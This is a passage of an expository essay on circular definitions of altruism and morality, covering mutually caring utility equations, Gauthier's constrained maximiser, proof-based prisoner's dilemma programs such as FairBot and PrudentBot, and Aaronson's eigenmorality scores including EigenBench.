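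Whether this sum settles depends on the *spectral radius* of *W*, which is roughly the factor by which concern grows or shrinks, in the long run, each time everyone passes it on. If it is below 1, each round eventually adds less than the one before, there is a single solution, and errors in judging one another shrink toward zero. For two people, the spectral radius is the square root of *ab*, ignoring any minus sign, so it is 0.5 when both weights are 0.5 and 2 when both are 2.

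A group can fail even if every pair in it is fine. Suppose three friends each give each of the others a weight of 0.6. Any two of them would be fine alone, because 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.36, which is below 1. With all three, each gives the others a total weight of 1.2, so the spectral radius is 1.2, which is above 1. If all three have an own value of 1 for a dinner, the equations give it an overall value of −5 for each of them, as if they all disliked it.

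In *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, the economist Theodore Bergstrom (1999) studies when a system like this gives everyone definite preferences about who gets what. He shows that the theory of *dominant-diagonal* matrices covers the well-behaved systems, and that it extends to an infinite line of generations who care about one another. A system is dominant-diagonal here if you can choose units for each person's values so that each person's weights on the others add up to less than 1, counting negative weights as positive.

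A weight above 1 isn't a problem in itself, because the size of a weight depends on the choice of units. Suppose Rosa gives Sam a weight of 2 and he gives her 0.25. If Sam's scores were all three times as large, the same feelings would be described by a weight of two thirds for Rosa and 0.75 for Sam, both below 1. The product of the weights, which is what matters for two people, is 0.5 in either set of units.

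Two people who give each other very unequal weights can therefore have definite preferences. If Rosa gives Sam a weight of 50 and he gives her 0.01, both want sandwiches, and Sam gets his way because Rosa hardly considers her own taste. Kennaway doubted that such a relationship could last, but another commenter claimed to have seen one.

### Counting only own preferences

The simplest remedy is for Rosa to care about Sam's own preferences and ignore the part of his satisfaction that comes from hers. Kennaway suggested replacing the original equations with

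*U* = *U*₁ + *aV*₁

*V* = *V*₁ + *bU*₁

The equations are no longer circular, because their right-hand sides contain only each person's own values. According to Simon and colleagues, Bell and Keeney argued for the same restriction in 2009, partly to avoid double counting. If Rosa's enjoyment pleases Sam, and his pleasure then pleases her, the original equations count her enjoyment more than once. Simon and colleagues reply that solving the equations directly avoids the infinite back-and-forth, but the solution still includes all the repeated counting.

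When two people's weights are nonnegative and multiply to less than 1, the remedy changes neither person's ranking. Rosa's new overall values are 3, 3.75 and 1.5, each three quarters of the old one. The remedy also works where the old equations fail. At a weight of 1, her values are 3, 5 and 3, and at a weight of 2 they are 3, 7.5 and 6, so she chooses Italian both times. The remedy can't help if nobody has preferences of their own, because it then adds up only zeros.

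Kennaway also considered stopping one step later, so that Rosa enjoys Sam's pleasure at her enjoyment but nothing further. He was unsure whether there was a principled way to choose between the two stopping points. With weights of 2, the extra step moves burgers from last place to second in Rosa's ranking, with scores of 17.5 for Italian, 15 for burgers and 6 for sandwiches.

Another commenter thought the original equations were more realistic, because happiness is better when shared. Suppose Rosa can eat burgers alone or with Sam, who gets no enjoyment from them himself but is pleased when she is. Under the original equations, with weights of 0.5, burgers are worth 3 to her if she eats alone and 4 if she eats with him. Under the remedy, they are worth 3 either way. Both versions lead to the same choice of what Rosa and Sam should eat together, but only the original equations give her a reason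 to invite him. A defender of the remedy answered that "own preference" means something different in each version, so one could add Sam's company to Rosa's own values. That works, but her own values then depend on who she eats with.

With three people, the remedy can also change the choice of dinner. Suppose Sam's sister Tess is coming. She scores Italian −4 and everything else 0, and cares only about her own meal. Sam gives Tess's overall value a weight of 0.5, and Rosa, who has never met her, gives it no weight. The original equations now give Rosa values of 4 for burgers, 3.67 for Italian and 2 for sandwiches. She switches to burgers because eating Italian would upset Tess, which would upset Sam. Under the remedy, Rosa ignores Sam's feelings about his sister and still wants Italian.

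We could restore the original ranking by giving Rosa a weight of 0.25 on Tess's own preferences. But to find that number, we would have to trace Rosa's concern through Sam, which the remedy was supposed to make unnecessary.

Anyone deciding for a group must also choose between doing what its members want and maximizing their total personal welfare. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* uses the own-preferences version throughout, and describes two parents who are considering buying their child an expensive toy. The toy would raise the child's personal welfare by 10 points and lower each parent's by 9. The parents don't care about each other, but each cares about the child as much as about themselves, so each sees a net gain of 1 point and wants to buy it. The child wants the toy too, but buying it would lower the family's total personal welfare by 8 points.

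A system that added up everyone's overall preferences would give the toy 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 points, because it would count the child's pleasure three times. A system that added up own preferences would not buy the toy. The family's unanimous wish might still be a reason to let them decide, but it doesn't show that the toy makes them better off in total.

### Does caring cost you influence?

Alignment researchers have argued over whether solving the full equations is unfair to generous people. In their example, four of five siblings give each of the others' overall values a weight of 0.1, while the eldest, Primus, gives each a weight of 0.2.

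Solving the equations shows that Primus's siblings give less weight to his own preferences than to one another's. Secundus, for example, gives Primus's preferences a weight of about 0.161 and those of each remaining sibling 0.176. In the sum of all five siblings' overall values, Primus's own preferences count eleven twelfths as much as anyone else's, though they would have counted equally if he had cared less about his siblings.

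One side objects that this punishes altruism. A perfectly selfish sibling would have the most influence, and the others would help that sibling and get nothing in return. If a group combines its members' preferences this way, people have an incentive to stop caring about the group, or to delay caring until after they join. This side would have each sibling count only the others' own preferences.

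The other side thinks Primus *should* count for less, since he gets more satisfaction from seeing his siblings do well. On this view, a theory of how to act should deal with bad incentives, and we shouldn't fix them by misdescribing what people want. This side also holds that leaving out indirect concern, such as Rosa's for Tess, disrespects people's preferences, because caring about someone includes caring about the people they care about. The first side accepts this point but doesn't know how to weigh it against the incentives.

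Primus gets some satisfaction from his brother's good fortune, but not nearly enough to make up for losing. Suppose the family can give Primus something worth 100 to him personally or give Secundus something worth 95. Adding up overall values favours Secundus, in the ratio 114 to 110. But by Primus's own overall values, the first option is worth about 113 and the second about 31.

Counting only own preferences solves just part of the problem. Each of the other siblings would then give Primus's own preferences a weight of 0.1, the same as they give one another's. But an outsider who added up the five overall values would still give Primus's own preferences a total weight of 1.4 and each of the others' 1.5, because Primus gives the others more weight than they give him. To treat all five equally, the outsider has to add up only the siblings' own preferences and leave out their concern for one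 another.

When a system serves several people, the incentives probably deserve more attention than the second side gives them. Zaire got more pie by refusing to listen, and users who learned that concern for others reduced their influence could hide that concern or stop caring. The case for describing people's concern in full is much stronger if nobody knows how the system combines preferences, or if nobody can change how much they care about others.

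### Can anyone see own preferences?

Every version of the remedy requires a learner to know people's own preferences, but *Taking into account another's preferences* acknowledges that it has no way to express the "ignoring you" part mathematically. Rosa's choices with Sam don't reveal her own preferences. With weights of 0.5, she behaves as if the three dinners were worth 3, 3.75 and 1.5. A woman who cared nothing for Sam but whose own values were 3, 3.75 and 1.5 would always choose the same dinner as Rosa. If a system mistook Rosa for this woman and then added half of Sam's own values to take him into account, it would count his preferences twice, and sandwiches would rise to tie with burgers.

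Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, suggest looking at how a person's choices change with the other person's preferences. They describe someone by a *preference function*, which gives the person's ranking of the options for every ranking the other might have. The function is *anchored* if the person follows one fixed ranking whenever the other is indifferent. They call this ranking the person's core preferences and interpret it as what the person would choose in isolation.

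The same test works on Rosa and Sam's equations. Suppose a noodle bar opens. Rosa's own value for it is 1.5 and Sam's is 3. Its overall value to Sam is 5, the same as Italian, so he doesn't mind which they choose. Rosa's overall values are 4 for noodles and 5 for Italian, a difference of 1, which is also the difference between her own values of 1.5 and 2.5.

Dziewulski and Woźny prove that a person has at most one core ranking if, for any two options that people could rank either way, the other person might also be indifferent between them. Without such ties, a learner can face two different core rankings that fit the same behaviour.

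Another approach is to let people order separately. Heifetz and colleagues consider people who each control only their own actions, which affect others only by changing the actor's own satisfaction. If Rosa's meal has no effect on what Sam eats, she best serves her overall values by ordering the dish she likes most, however much she cares about him. (This assumes that *ab* is below 1. With weights of 2 on each side, the solved equations imply that she should order the dish she likes least.) Each person's order is therefore evidence of their own preferences, as long as neither orders out of politeness.

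When people order separately, an observer can't tell from their orders how much they care about each other. Heifetz and colleagues adapt an example from Bergstrom's *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* (1989), in which Romeo and Juliet love spaghetti and each other. In their version, Romeo gives Juliet's happiness a weight of 2, and she gives his a weight of 0.25. Each starts with one portion and can buy or sell spaghetti, but decides only how much to eat. They end up eating one portion each, though both would be happier if Romeo ate 0.29 portions and Juliet ate 1.71. An observer who saw only what they bought would learn that both like spaghetti, but not how much Romeo cares about Juliet.

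Simon and colleagues would ask people directly. An analyst first finds each person's own values by standard methods, then asks questions such as whether they would give up two hours of leisure this weekend to raise their spouse's overall satisfaction from its lowest possible level to its highest. Simon and colleagues concede that the functions describing overall satisfaction are opaque to the people answering, but think the idea is easy to grasp. Such questions could separate Rosa's concern for Sam from her own taste. They also depend on Rosa understanding what satisfies Sam, and on both of them being candid about what they want, which they are not in the "whatever you want" conversation.

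Dziewulski and Woźny are wary of adding one person's utility to another's, because Sam's choices show how he ranks the options but not what utility number to give each one. In their example, two sets of numbers describe the same ranking for one person, but a second person who adds those numbers to their own utility gets opposite preferences depending on which set they use. A preference function avoids this problem by using only rankings.

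Using rankings also changes the result for people with no preferences of their own. Dziewulski and Woźny define a *conformist* as someone whose ranking is always the same as the other person's. A conformist is indifferent whenever the other person is, so a conformist's core preference is total indifference. By their measure, nobody is more altruistic than a conformist, because nobody's choices suit the other person better. An AI system told only to value what Sam favours would also be a conformist, and it would have a definite ranking if Sam has preferences of his own.

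If Sam is also a conformist and defers to the system, every ranking they share satisfies both definitions. Burgers first and sandwiches first therefore fit equally well. When they weighted each other's scores by a half instead of copying rankings, indifference was the only solution. Dziewulski and Woźny study only one-way influence, from a parent who chooses to a descendant who lives with the choice, and leave the two-way case to future research.

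## Agents that cooperate with those who cooperate

Rosa cared about Sam regardless of what he was like. Many people instead reserve their kindness for others who are kind, so they favour a disposition whose definition refers to the same disposition in other people.

Suppose a town has people of type 1 and people of type 2, and everyone of either type likes helping 1s and hurting 2s. Both types have the same preferences, so calling the 1s kind and the 2s unkind wouldn't describe any difference in character, even though their neighbours treat them differently. If all the 2s wore red hats, the neighbours would have a difference to respond to, but their preference would be about hats, not character.

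*Interdependent preference models as a theory of intentions* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2016) describes each person by a *behavioural type*, which combines observable characteristics, such as a hat, with a personality. The paper defines a canonical space of these types and gives a condition that identifies which collections of types are equivalent to parts of that space. People with the same characteristics and personality have the same type, even if a model labels them differently. A model of reciprocity therefore needs a real difference between people for those who reciprocate to respond to.

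We can look for such a difference one level at a time. A town might contain saints, who help everyone; misers, who help no one; and fair dealers, who help strangers but not anyone they know to be a miser. Asking people whether they would help a stranger separates the misers from the rest. Asking whether they would help a known miser then separates the saints from the fair dealers. In the town of 1s and 2s, everyone answers the question about strangers the same way, so there are no separate groups for the next question to ask about. Bergemann, Morris and Takahashi (2017), in *Interdependent preferences and strategic distinguishability*, prove that some game is guaranteed to make two types behave differently exactly when their preferences differ at some level of such a hierarchy.

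*Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) has the same circularity in its model of evolution. Each type includes a utility function that takes the opponent's type as an input, so the definition of a type refers to types. The paper avoids this by fixing a list of feasible preferences in advance instead of allowing all possible ones.

### Kindness of one's own

Another remedy is to give each person some kindness that doesn't depend on anyone else's. Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, describes a model of this sort by the economist David Levine. Say Greta's own altruism is *g* and Hal's is *h*. The weight she puts on his payoff is

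(*g* + *bh*) / (1 + *b*)

where *b* measures how much his altruism matters to her. If *b* is 0, she treats everyone alike. If *b* is 1, the weight is halfway between her altruism and his.

Suppose *b* is 1 for both Greta and Hal, *g* is 0.6 and *h* is −0.2. Greta gives another person like herself a weight of 0.6 and gives Hal 0.2. Hal gives Greta 0.2 and another person like himself −0.2, so he would give up a little to hurt that person. The numbers *g* and *h* anchor the meaning of "kind".

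In Levine's model, people can't see each other's altruism and have to infer it from behaviour, which gives a selfish person a reason to act generously. Gul and Pesendorfer designed their reciprocity model to distinguish this strategic generosity from genuine generosity.

People also seem to judge kindness by what someone could have done. Sobel cites experiments in which one person proposes how to split 100 units of money and the other either accepts or rejects the split, with rejection leaving both with nothing. People are more likely to reject an 80–20 split if the proposer could have offered 50–50. The economist Matthew Rabin modelled this by letting the weight a person gives to another's payoff depend on what each expects the other to do.

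Expectations anchor kindness less firmly than a fixed altruism parameter does, because the same two people can be kind or unkind depending on what they expect. In one of Sobel's examples, a man and a woman each choose between a boxing match and the opera. He gets 2 and she gets 1 if they meet at the match, the reverse holds at the opera, and both get 0 if they go separately. Each gives the other's payoff a weight of 0.8 when expecting to meet and −0.8 when expecting not to. If they expect him at the match and her at the opera, each thinks the other is being nasty. Joining her would bring him 1 and her 2, which he scores as 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so he stays at the match for 0. She stays at the opera for the same reason. But if they expect to meet at either place, they will, and each will think well of the other.

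### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each might get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

In *Morals by Agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier describes a *constrained maximiser*, someone disposed to behave morally towards people who are similarly disposed. According to MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, he argues that it is rational to acquire this disposition because having it brings the highest utility one can practically attain in dealing with such people. Critics including Holly Smith and Peter Danielson objected that the disposition is circular.

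One version of the objection is that the definition doesn't settle who the constrained maximisers are. In an example with four merchant families, a family counts as a constrained maximiser exactly when it deals fairly with constrained maximisers and cheats everyone else. The Ashes and Birches deal fairly within and between their two families and cheat everyone else. The Cedars and Elms do the same. The definition fits if the constrained maximisers are the Ashes and Birches, and also if they are the Cedars and Elms. It also fits if no family is one, since a constrained maximiser would then have to cheat everyone, and none of the four families does. Adding a fifth family that cheats everyone, including its own members, rules out that last answer but leaves the other two.

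Closed circles like these can do very well. Wang and Wu (2023), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, model a population in which agents choose their partners and higher-earning types spread. They show that a type that gets satisfaction only from dealing with its own members, and aims with them for the highest joint payoff, earns on average at least as much as any competitor, even when nobody can observe types directly. Under random matching, by contrast, conditional cooperators die out if types are hidden, because they can't adjust their behaviour to their opponents (Güth and Kliemt 1998, cited in Wang and Wu). Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, find that when opponents can see each other's types, evolution in most games favours preferences that discriminate between types. We can't use these results to determine which circle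 Gauthier's term refers to, because the models give each type a label that makes "my own type" definite.

The other version of the objection is that even if two people are constrained maximisers, this doesn't determine what they will do. Each cooperates if the other does and defects if the other defects, so both cooperating and both defecting are consistent outcomes. The truth-teller sentence has the same problem. This weakens Gauthier's argument more than a vague definition would, because he recommends the disposition on the grounds that it benefits the person who has it. If two constrained maximisers may just as well defect, they might do no better than ordinary selfish people.

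### Replies from similarity

One reply is that rational players can reason their way to the better outcome. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes a version of this argument by J. V. Howard. He argues that two perfectly rational players in the same position will make the same choice, just as two good students who do the same sum get the same answer. They will therefore get 2 each if they cooperate or 1 each if they defect, so both should cooperate. The argument works, but only for players who can be sure they reason alike. Barasz and colleagues call it controversial to suppose that knowing you have similar abilities is enough.

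If each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before choosing, the programs can check for similarity directly. In the 1980s, Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates exactly when the other program's code is identical to its own, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot. Comparing the two texts doesn't require predicting what either program will do, so there is no circle of predictions.

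Requiring an exact match is also very restrictive. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect. A programmer could supply a list of acceptable programs, but that would settle in advance who the cooperators are, as with the Ashes and the Cedars.

A more flexible program might run the other's code to predict what it will do. If the other program does the same, each simulation starts another simulation, and neither program ever reaches a decision.

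### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof and defects otherwise. The proof has to use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the counting numbers, which can also be used to describe what programs do.

Vladimir Slepnev first showed that two FairBots always cooperate with each other, although mutual defection might also seem possible. They cooperate because of *Löb's theorem*: if arithmetic can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true" for some statement *S*, it can prove *S*.

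Let *S* be the statement "both programs cooperate". If *S* has a proof, each FairBot can use it to prove that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. Arithmetic can prove this implication from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can therefore prove *S*, and the FairBots find the proof.

This can look like getting something for nothing, so it helps to see why the theorem works.

1. Write a sentence, *L*, that reads "If *L* is provable, then both programs cooperate." Logicians have a standard technique for building such self-referring sentences in arithmetic.
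2. Suppose *L* has a proof. Arithmetic can check that proof, so it can also prove "*L* is provable". Together with *L* itself, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, they do cooperate, because of how their code works.
4. So if *L* is provable, both programs cooperate. That is exactly what *L* states, so we have just proved *L*.
5. Since *L* is provable, both programs cooperate.

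The argument depends on step 3, which follows here from the FairBots' code. That step is usually unavailable for other statements, because arithmetic can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

### Why this circle has one answer

To work out what such programs do, Barasz and colleagues use Kripke semantics, a method from logic that we can picture as a ladder. A statement counts as provable on a rung if it is true on every rung below. The bottom rung has no rungs below it, so every statement counts as provable there. The programs' actual behaviour is the behaviour that stops changing as we climb.

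The table shows FairBot and three variants, each playing against a copy of itself. C stands for cooperate and D for defect.

| Program | Bottom rung | Next rung | Next rung | Settles on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates if it can prove the other cooperates; otherwise defects (FairBot) | C | C | C | Both cooperate |
| Defects if it can prove the other defects; otherwise cooperates | D | D | D | Both defect |
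| Cooperates if it can prove the other defects; otherwise defects | C | D | D | Both defect |
| Defects if it can prove the other cooperates; otherwise cooperates | D | C | C | Both cooperate |

We never need a starting guess, because each rung depends only on the rungs below it, and the bottom rung acts as a base clause. But "cooperate exactly when the other does" makes each player's choice depend on the other's choice *on the same rung*, and the lower rungs don't determine whether they play C or D. Two copies can't follow "cooperate exactly when the other defects" at all, though the proof-seeking version in the third row has a definite outcome.

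Barasz and colleagues rely on a general theorem that if a definition mentions the thing it defines only inside claims about what is provable, any two solutions are provably equivalent. So proof-seeking programs can refer to each other in complicated ways and still have only one outcome.

The first two rows show that the programmer determines the outcome by choosing which action requires a proof. Without the references to proof, "cooperate if the other cooperates, otherwise defect" and "defect if the other defects, otherwise cooperate" are the same rule. With them, two FairBots cooperate with each other, while two agents following the second rule defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues attribute FairBot's cooperation to its positive criterion for acting, which requires a proof to cooperate but none to defect.

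### From logic to working programs

FairBot can cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and with some that use different axioms. If arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

A real program can't search through infinitely many possible proofs. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot limited to proofs up to some length still cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough. This follows from a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* develops. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) restates the result as a *program equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by submitting a different program. For example, if one player replaces FairBot with a program that always defects, the other player's FairBot defects too, so the player who switched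 gets 1 instead of 2.

So there is a precise reply to Gauthier's critics, but it applies to unusual agents. Barasz and colleagues stress that their setting is artificial, because the agents exchange code with perfect reliability and run computations that may be impossibly long. They think people's ability to read one another only slightly resembles this setting. They claim to have shown that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

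### Which cooperators deserve it

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, since defecting would bring a payoff of 3 instead of 2 at no risk. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that could mutate and put you in hospital but won't. Hardly anyone would repay the virus by infecting their friends.

Their improved program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against DefectBot, which defects against everyone. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but not with CooperateBot. This is closer to Gauthier's idea, because an unconditional cooperator isn't "similarly disposed".

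Programs of this kind need the extra test. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program considers only whether its opponent provably cooperates with it, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot, because both opponents pass that one test. To tell them apart, it has to check how they act toward another program, just as we had to ask who would help a miser. DefectBot is useful for this because its behaviour doesn't depend on any other program's.

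For the extra test, PrudentBot needs an additional axiom stating that arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent, and arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

PrudentBot isn't the best possible program either. If two programs of this kind ever behave differently, some third program will cooperate with one and defect against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that it can prove cooperate with DefectBot. Each program's behaviour is definite, but a programmer choosing which one to submit needs some idea of which opponents it will meet.

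### What the payoff table supplies

The logic doesn't determine which of the two actions is cooperative. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" in FairBot's code gives the program in the second row of the table, and the same theorem proves that two copies of it defect. We call an action cooperation because of how much each player gains or loses from it, as recorded in the payoff table, which FairBot's design takes as given.

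When several outcomes would suit both players, the payoffs alone don't determine which one they should choose. Barasz and colleagues observe that programs like FairBot turn other games into coordination or bargaining problems but don't solve those problems. In their example, three agents lose a fixed prize unless a majority agrees on how to divide it. The agents can read each other's code, but they still have to settle on a division.

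The limitation is clearest if we use proofs to define values. Suppose two systems choosing dinner each favour an option exactly when they can prove that the other favours it. Löb's theorem applies to each option separately, so both systems favour burgers, Italian food, sandwiches and burning down the restaurant equally. If they instead disfavour an option when they can prove that the other disfavours it, and favour it otherwise, they disfavour everything. Each definition determines the systems' values uniquely, but neither ranks any option above another.

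Giving each system likes of its own would solve this problem. Suppose each system favours an option exactly when it likes the option and can prove that the other system favours it. If each can tell what the other likes by reading its code, they favour exactly the options they both like.

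## Eigenmorality: ranking people by how they treat the highly ranked

Gauthier's definition sorts people into constrained maximisers and everyone else. In *Eigenmorality* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson starts from almost the same circular definition but allows degrees of morality. He suggests that a moral person is someone who cooperates with other moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. If each person's morality is a number, we can look for numbers that fit this definition, as we did for Rosa and Sam.

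Aaronson had the idea in about 1997, when he was 16 and impressed by new methods for ranking web pages. One of these, PageRank, became the basis of Google. It counts a page as important if important pages link to it. This sounds circular, but a computer can work out the ranking. Aaronson wondered what other circular problems the same mathematics could solve.

In his version, everyone starts with the same number of "morality credits". In each round, people earn credits by cooperating, and they earn more for cooperating with someone who already has more. Helping a person with 10 credits earns twice as much as giving the same help to a person with 5. The totals usually keep growing, so we track only each person's share of the credits and repeat the process until the shares stop changing.

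If *c*ᵢⱼ is how much person *i* cooperates with person *j*, and *x*ⱼ is *j*'s credits, then *i*'s new total in each round is the sum of *c*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ over everyone in the community. The proportions have settled when a round multiplies everybody's credits by the same number. A list of credits with this property is an *eigenvector* of the table of cooperation rates, and the multiplying number is its *eigenvalue*. A table can have several eigenvectors, and Aaronson uses the *principal* one, which has the largest eigenvalue.

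A web page gains PageRank from the pages that link to it, whereas a person in Aaronson's scheme gains credits from how they treat others. Someone whom everybody helps but who helps nobody therefore gets no credits.

### Eigenjesus and eigenmoses

Aaronson's former student Tyler Singer-Clark (2014), in *Morality metrics on iterated prisoner's dilemma players*, tried the idea on computer programs. In the *iterated* prisoner's dilemma, two programs play the game many times, and each can base its next move on what the other has done so far. Singer-Clark ran a tournament in which every program played every other. The entrants included programs that always cooperate, always defect or play at random, along with several versions of tit-for-tat, which cooperates on the first turn and then copies its opponent's last move. He then scored the programs' morality from how often each had cooperated with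 each of the others, ignoring the points they won.

He and Aaronson defined two scores. *Eigenjesus* measures cooperation on a scale from 0 to 1, so a program never loses credits by cooperating, even with a villain. *Eigenmoses* uses a scale from −1 to 1. A villain can then have negative credits, and defecting against such a villain earns positive credits, because a negative times a negative is positive.

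*Calculate Morality Metrics*, a documentation page for the Axelrod software library, which runs these tournaments, gives an example with four programs. One of them, Grudger, cooperates until its opponent defects, then defects for the rest of the game.

| Program | Rate of cooperation with Defector | Rate with each of the others | Eigenjesus | Eigenmoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
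| Defector | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.37 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.005 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Grudger | 0.005 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

We can check the eigenjesus scores by hand, counting each program's play against a copy of itself. If every program starts with 1 credit, the first round gives Cooperator 4, Defector 0, and tit-for-tat and Grudger about 3 each. In the second round, Defector has no credits to pass on, so Cooperator earns nothing by cooperating with it. Cooperator, tit-for-tat and Grudger all get about 10, and they stay level from then on. Under eigenmoses, Defector's credits turn negative after the first round, so Cooperator loses credits by cooperating with it, while tit-for-tat and Grudger gain credits by defecting against it.

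The full tournament gave similar results. By Aaronson's account, the program that always cooperates had the highest eigenjesus score and the one that always defects had the lowest, both of which were mathematically guaranteed. Tit-for-tat came somewhere in the middle. Eigenmoses ranked tit-for-two-tats, a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat, first and tit-for-tat sixth. The program that always cooperates finished below the median, and the one that always defects came last again, though this time that wasn't mathematically guaranteed.

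Aaronson thinks these rankings fit people's intuitions fairly well. But the two scores differ on whether unconditional kindness is a virtue, and the credits don't determine which is right. He acknowledges that choosing a score is a moral judgment, and cites Rebecca Newberger Goldstein's book *Plato at the Googleplex*, in which Plato leads a Google programmer to the same conclusion. He replies that Google's engineers also needed some prior notion of importance to design their ranking, and the ranking is still useful. That is a good defence of a score that estimates something, since people who search the web can tell whether they found what they wanted, but it doesn't help someone who wants the score to define morality.

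Molnar, Hammond and Fu (2023), in *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also object that a program's moral score depends on who else is playing. They consider this the most serious objection. If Defector leaves the four-program tournament, the other three always cooperate and their eigenmoses scores become equal, so Cooperator catches up with tit-for-tat without changing its behaviour. Molnar and colleagues instead average each program's conduct over every possible opponent that chooses each move by looking only at the other player's last one, so their measures don't depend on who else is in the tournament. The measures also aren't circular. Two of them measure how far a program returns the treatment it gets, but that treatment consists only of the opponent's moves, and the opponent's own moral score isn't used.

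### When there is only one answer

Suppose no cooperation rate is negative and a chain of cooperation leads from each person to every other. Ann needn't cooperate with Carl directly if she cooperates with Ben and he cooperates with Carl. The Perron–Frobenius theorem then guarantees that only one set of proportions fits the definition without giving anyone a negative score, and that everyone's score is above zero. The scores can be unique even when some of these chains are missing. Defector cooperates with nobody, so no chain leads from it to the others, yet the four programs still have only one set of eigenjesus scores.

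Repeated updating can fail to find the solution even when there is only one. Suppose a shopkeeper and each of her two customers cooperate with each other, but the customers never meet. If all three start with 1 credit, the shopkeeper has 2 after one round and the customers have 1 each. After the second round all three have 2, and after the third she again has twice as many as each customer. The proportions alternate forever and never reach the solution, in which she has about 1.41 times as many credits as each customer. If everyone also keeps their old credits in each round, the ratio goes 3 to 2, 7 to 5, 17 to 12, and approaches that solution.

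The theorem doesn't cover eigenmoses, which uses negative numbers. Eigenmoses always has a second solution, because the equations still hold if we reverse the sign of every score. Defector then gets 0.37, while the other three programs count as villains who are kind to villains and mostly cruel to the one good player. Starting everyone with positive credits rules this out in practice. If everyone started with −1, the same updating would lead to the reversed scores. So eigenmoses depends on an initial presumption that people are good.

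*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025), inspired by Aaronson's post, uses the theorem to score language models. The models answer questions, mostly from an online discussion forum. Other models then compare pairs of answers against a written list of criteria for, say, kindness, without knowing which model wrote which. From these comparisons, Chang and colleagues estimate how much each judge trusts each model, and the judgments of highly scored models count for more. Their formula gives every judge some trust in every model, so the theorem's condition always holds.

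The weighting assumes that models that better meet the criteria are also better at judging whether others do. Chang and colleagues think this probably holds for kindness but may not for plain speaking. They report that the resulting scores closely match those from human judges. The method also recovered the models' ranking on a set of test questions without the answer key. Both checks treat the scores as evidence of something that doesn't depend on the models' opinions. If the scores defined kindness, agreement with human judges wouldn't be a reason to trust them.

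### Two groups that keep to themselves

Suppose a town has six Greens and four Blues. Each person cooperates fully with everyone in their own group, including themselves, and never with anyone in the other group. No chain of cooperation connects the groups, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Aaronson's rule multiplies each Green's credits by six in every round and each Blue's by four. The Greens start with 60% of all credits, and their share rises to 77% after two rounds and 99% after ten, eventually approaching 100%. If the town has five of each, both groups' credits grow at the same rate, so each group keeps its starting share, and any split between the groups would satisfy the equations.

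With six Greens and four Blues, giving all the credits to the Blues also satisfies the definition, because each round then multiplies every Blue's credits by four and leaves the Greens at zero. Choosing the principal eigenvector rules this out, since six is more than four. But the idea that moral people cooperate with moral people is no reason to prefer the faster-growing solution.

Peter Erwin, a commenter on the post, thought the method really measures something like a group's size multiplied by its solidarity. The example supports this. If the Greens cooperated with their own group only half the time, their credits would be multiplied by three in each round, and the four loyal Blues would end up with all the credit.

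One way to remove the advantage of size is to give everyone the same amount of trust to hand out. PageRank does this by dividing a page's vote among the pages it links to. Sep Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina took the same approach in EigenTrust, which they introduced in 2003 to find trustworthy computers in file-sharing networks. According to *Zoo of Centralities* (2025), each computer adds up its ratings of every other computer, treats negative totals as zero, and divides each total by their sum so that its trust adds up to 1. As with PageRank, a computer's score depends on who trusts it.

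Chang and colleagues suggest a way to picture such scores using a committee in which each chair picks the next, choosing people in proportion to how much the chair trusts them. A person's score is the fraction of the time they spend as chair.

In our town, each chair picks a successor from their own group, Green or Blue, so the first chair's group always holds the position. If we draw the first chair by lot, the Greens' combined score equals the chance of drawing a Green. Every split of the total score between the two groups satisfies the equations, whether the groups have five members each or 98 and 2.

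A little trust between the groups can settle the split. Suppose the Greens give 1% of their trust to Blues, and the Blues give 2% of theirs to Greens. The chair passes between the groups equally often in each direction only if the Greens hold it two thirds of the time. This is now the only solution, and it would be the same if the Blues outnumbered the Greens, because it depends entirely on the ratio between the two percentages. If the percentages were swapped, the Blues would have two thirds. A few people's chance friendships can therefore determine the answer that the theorem guarantees.

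### Trust from outside

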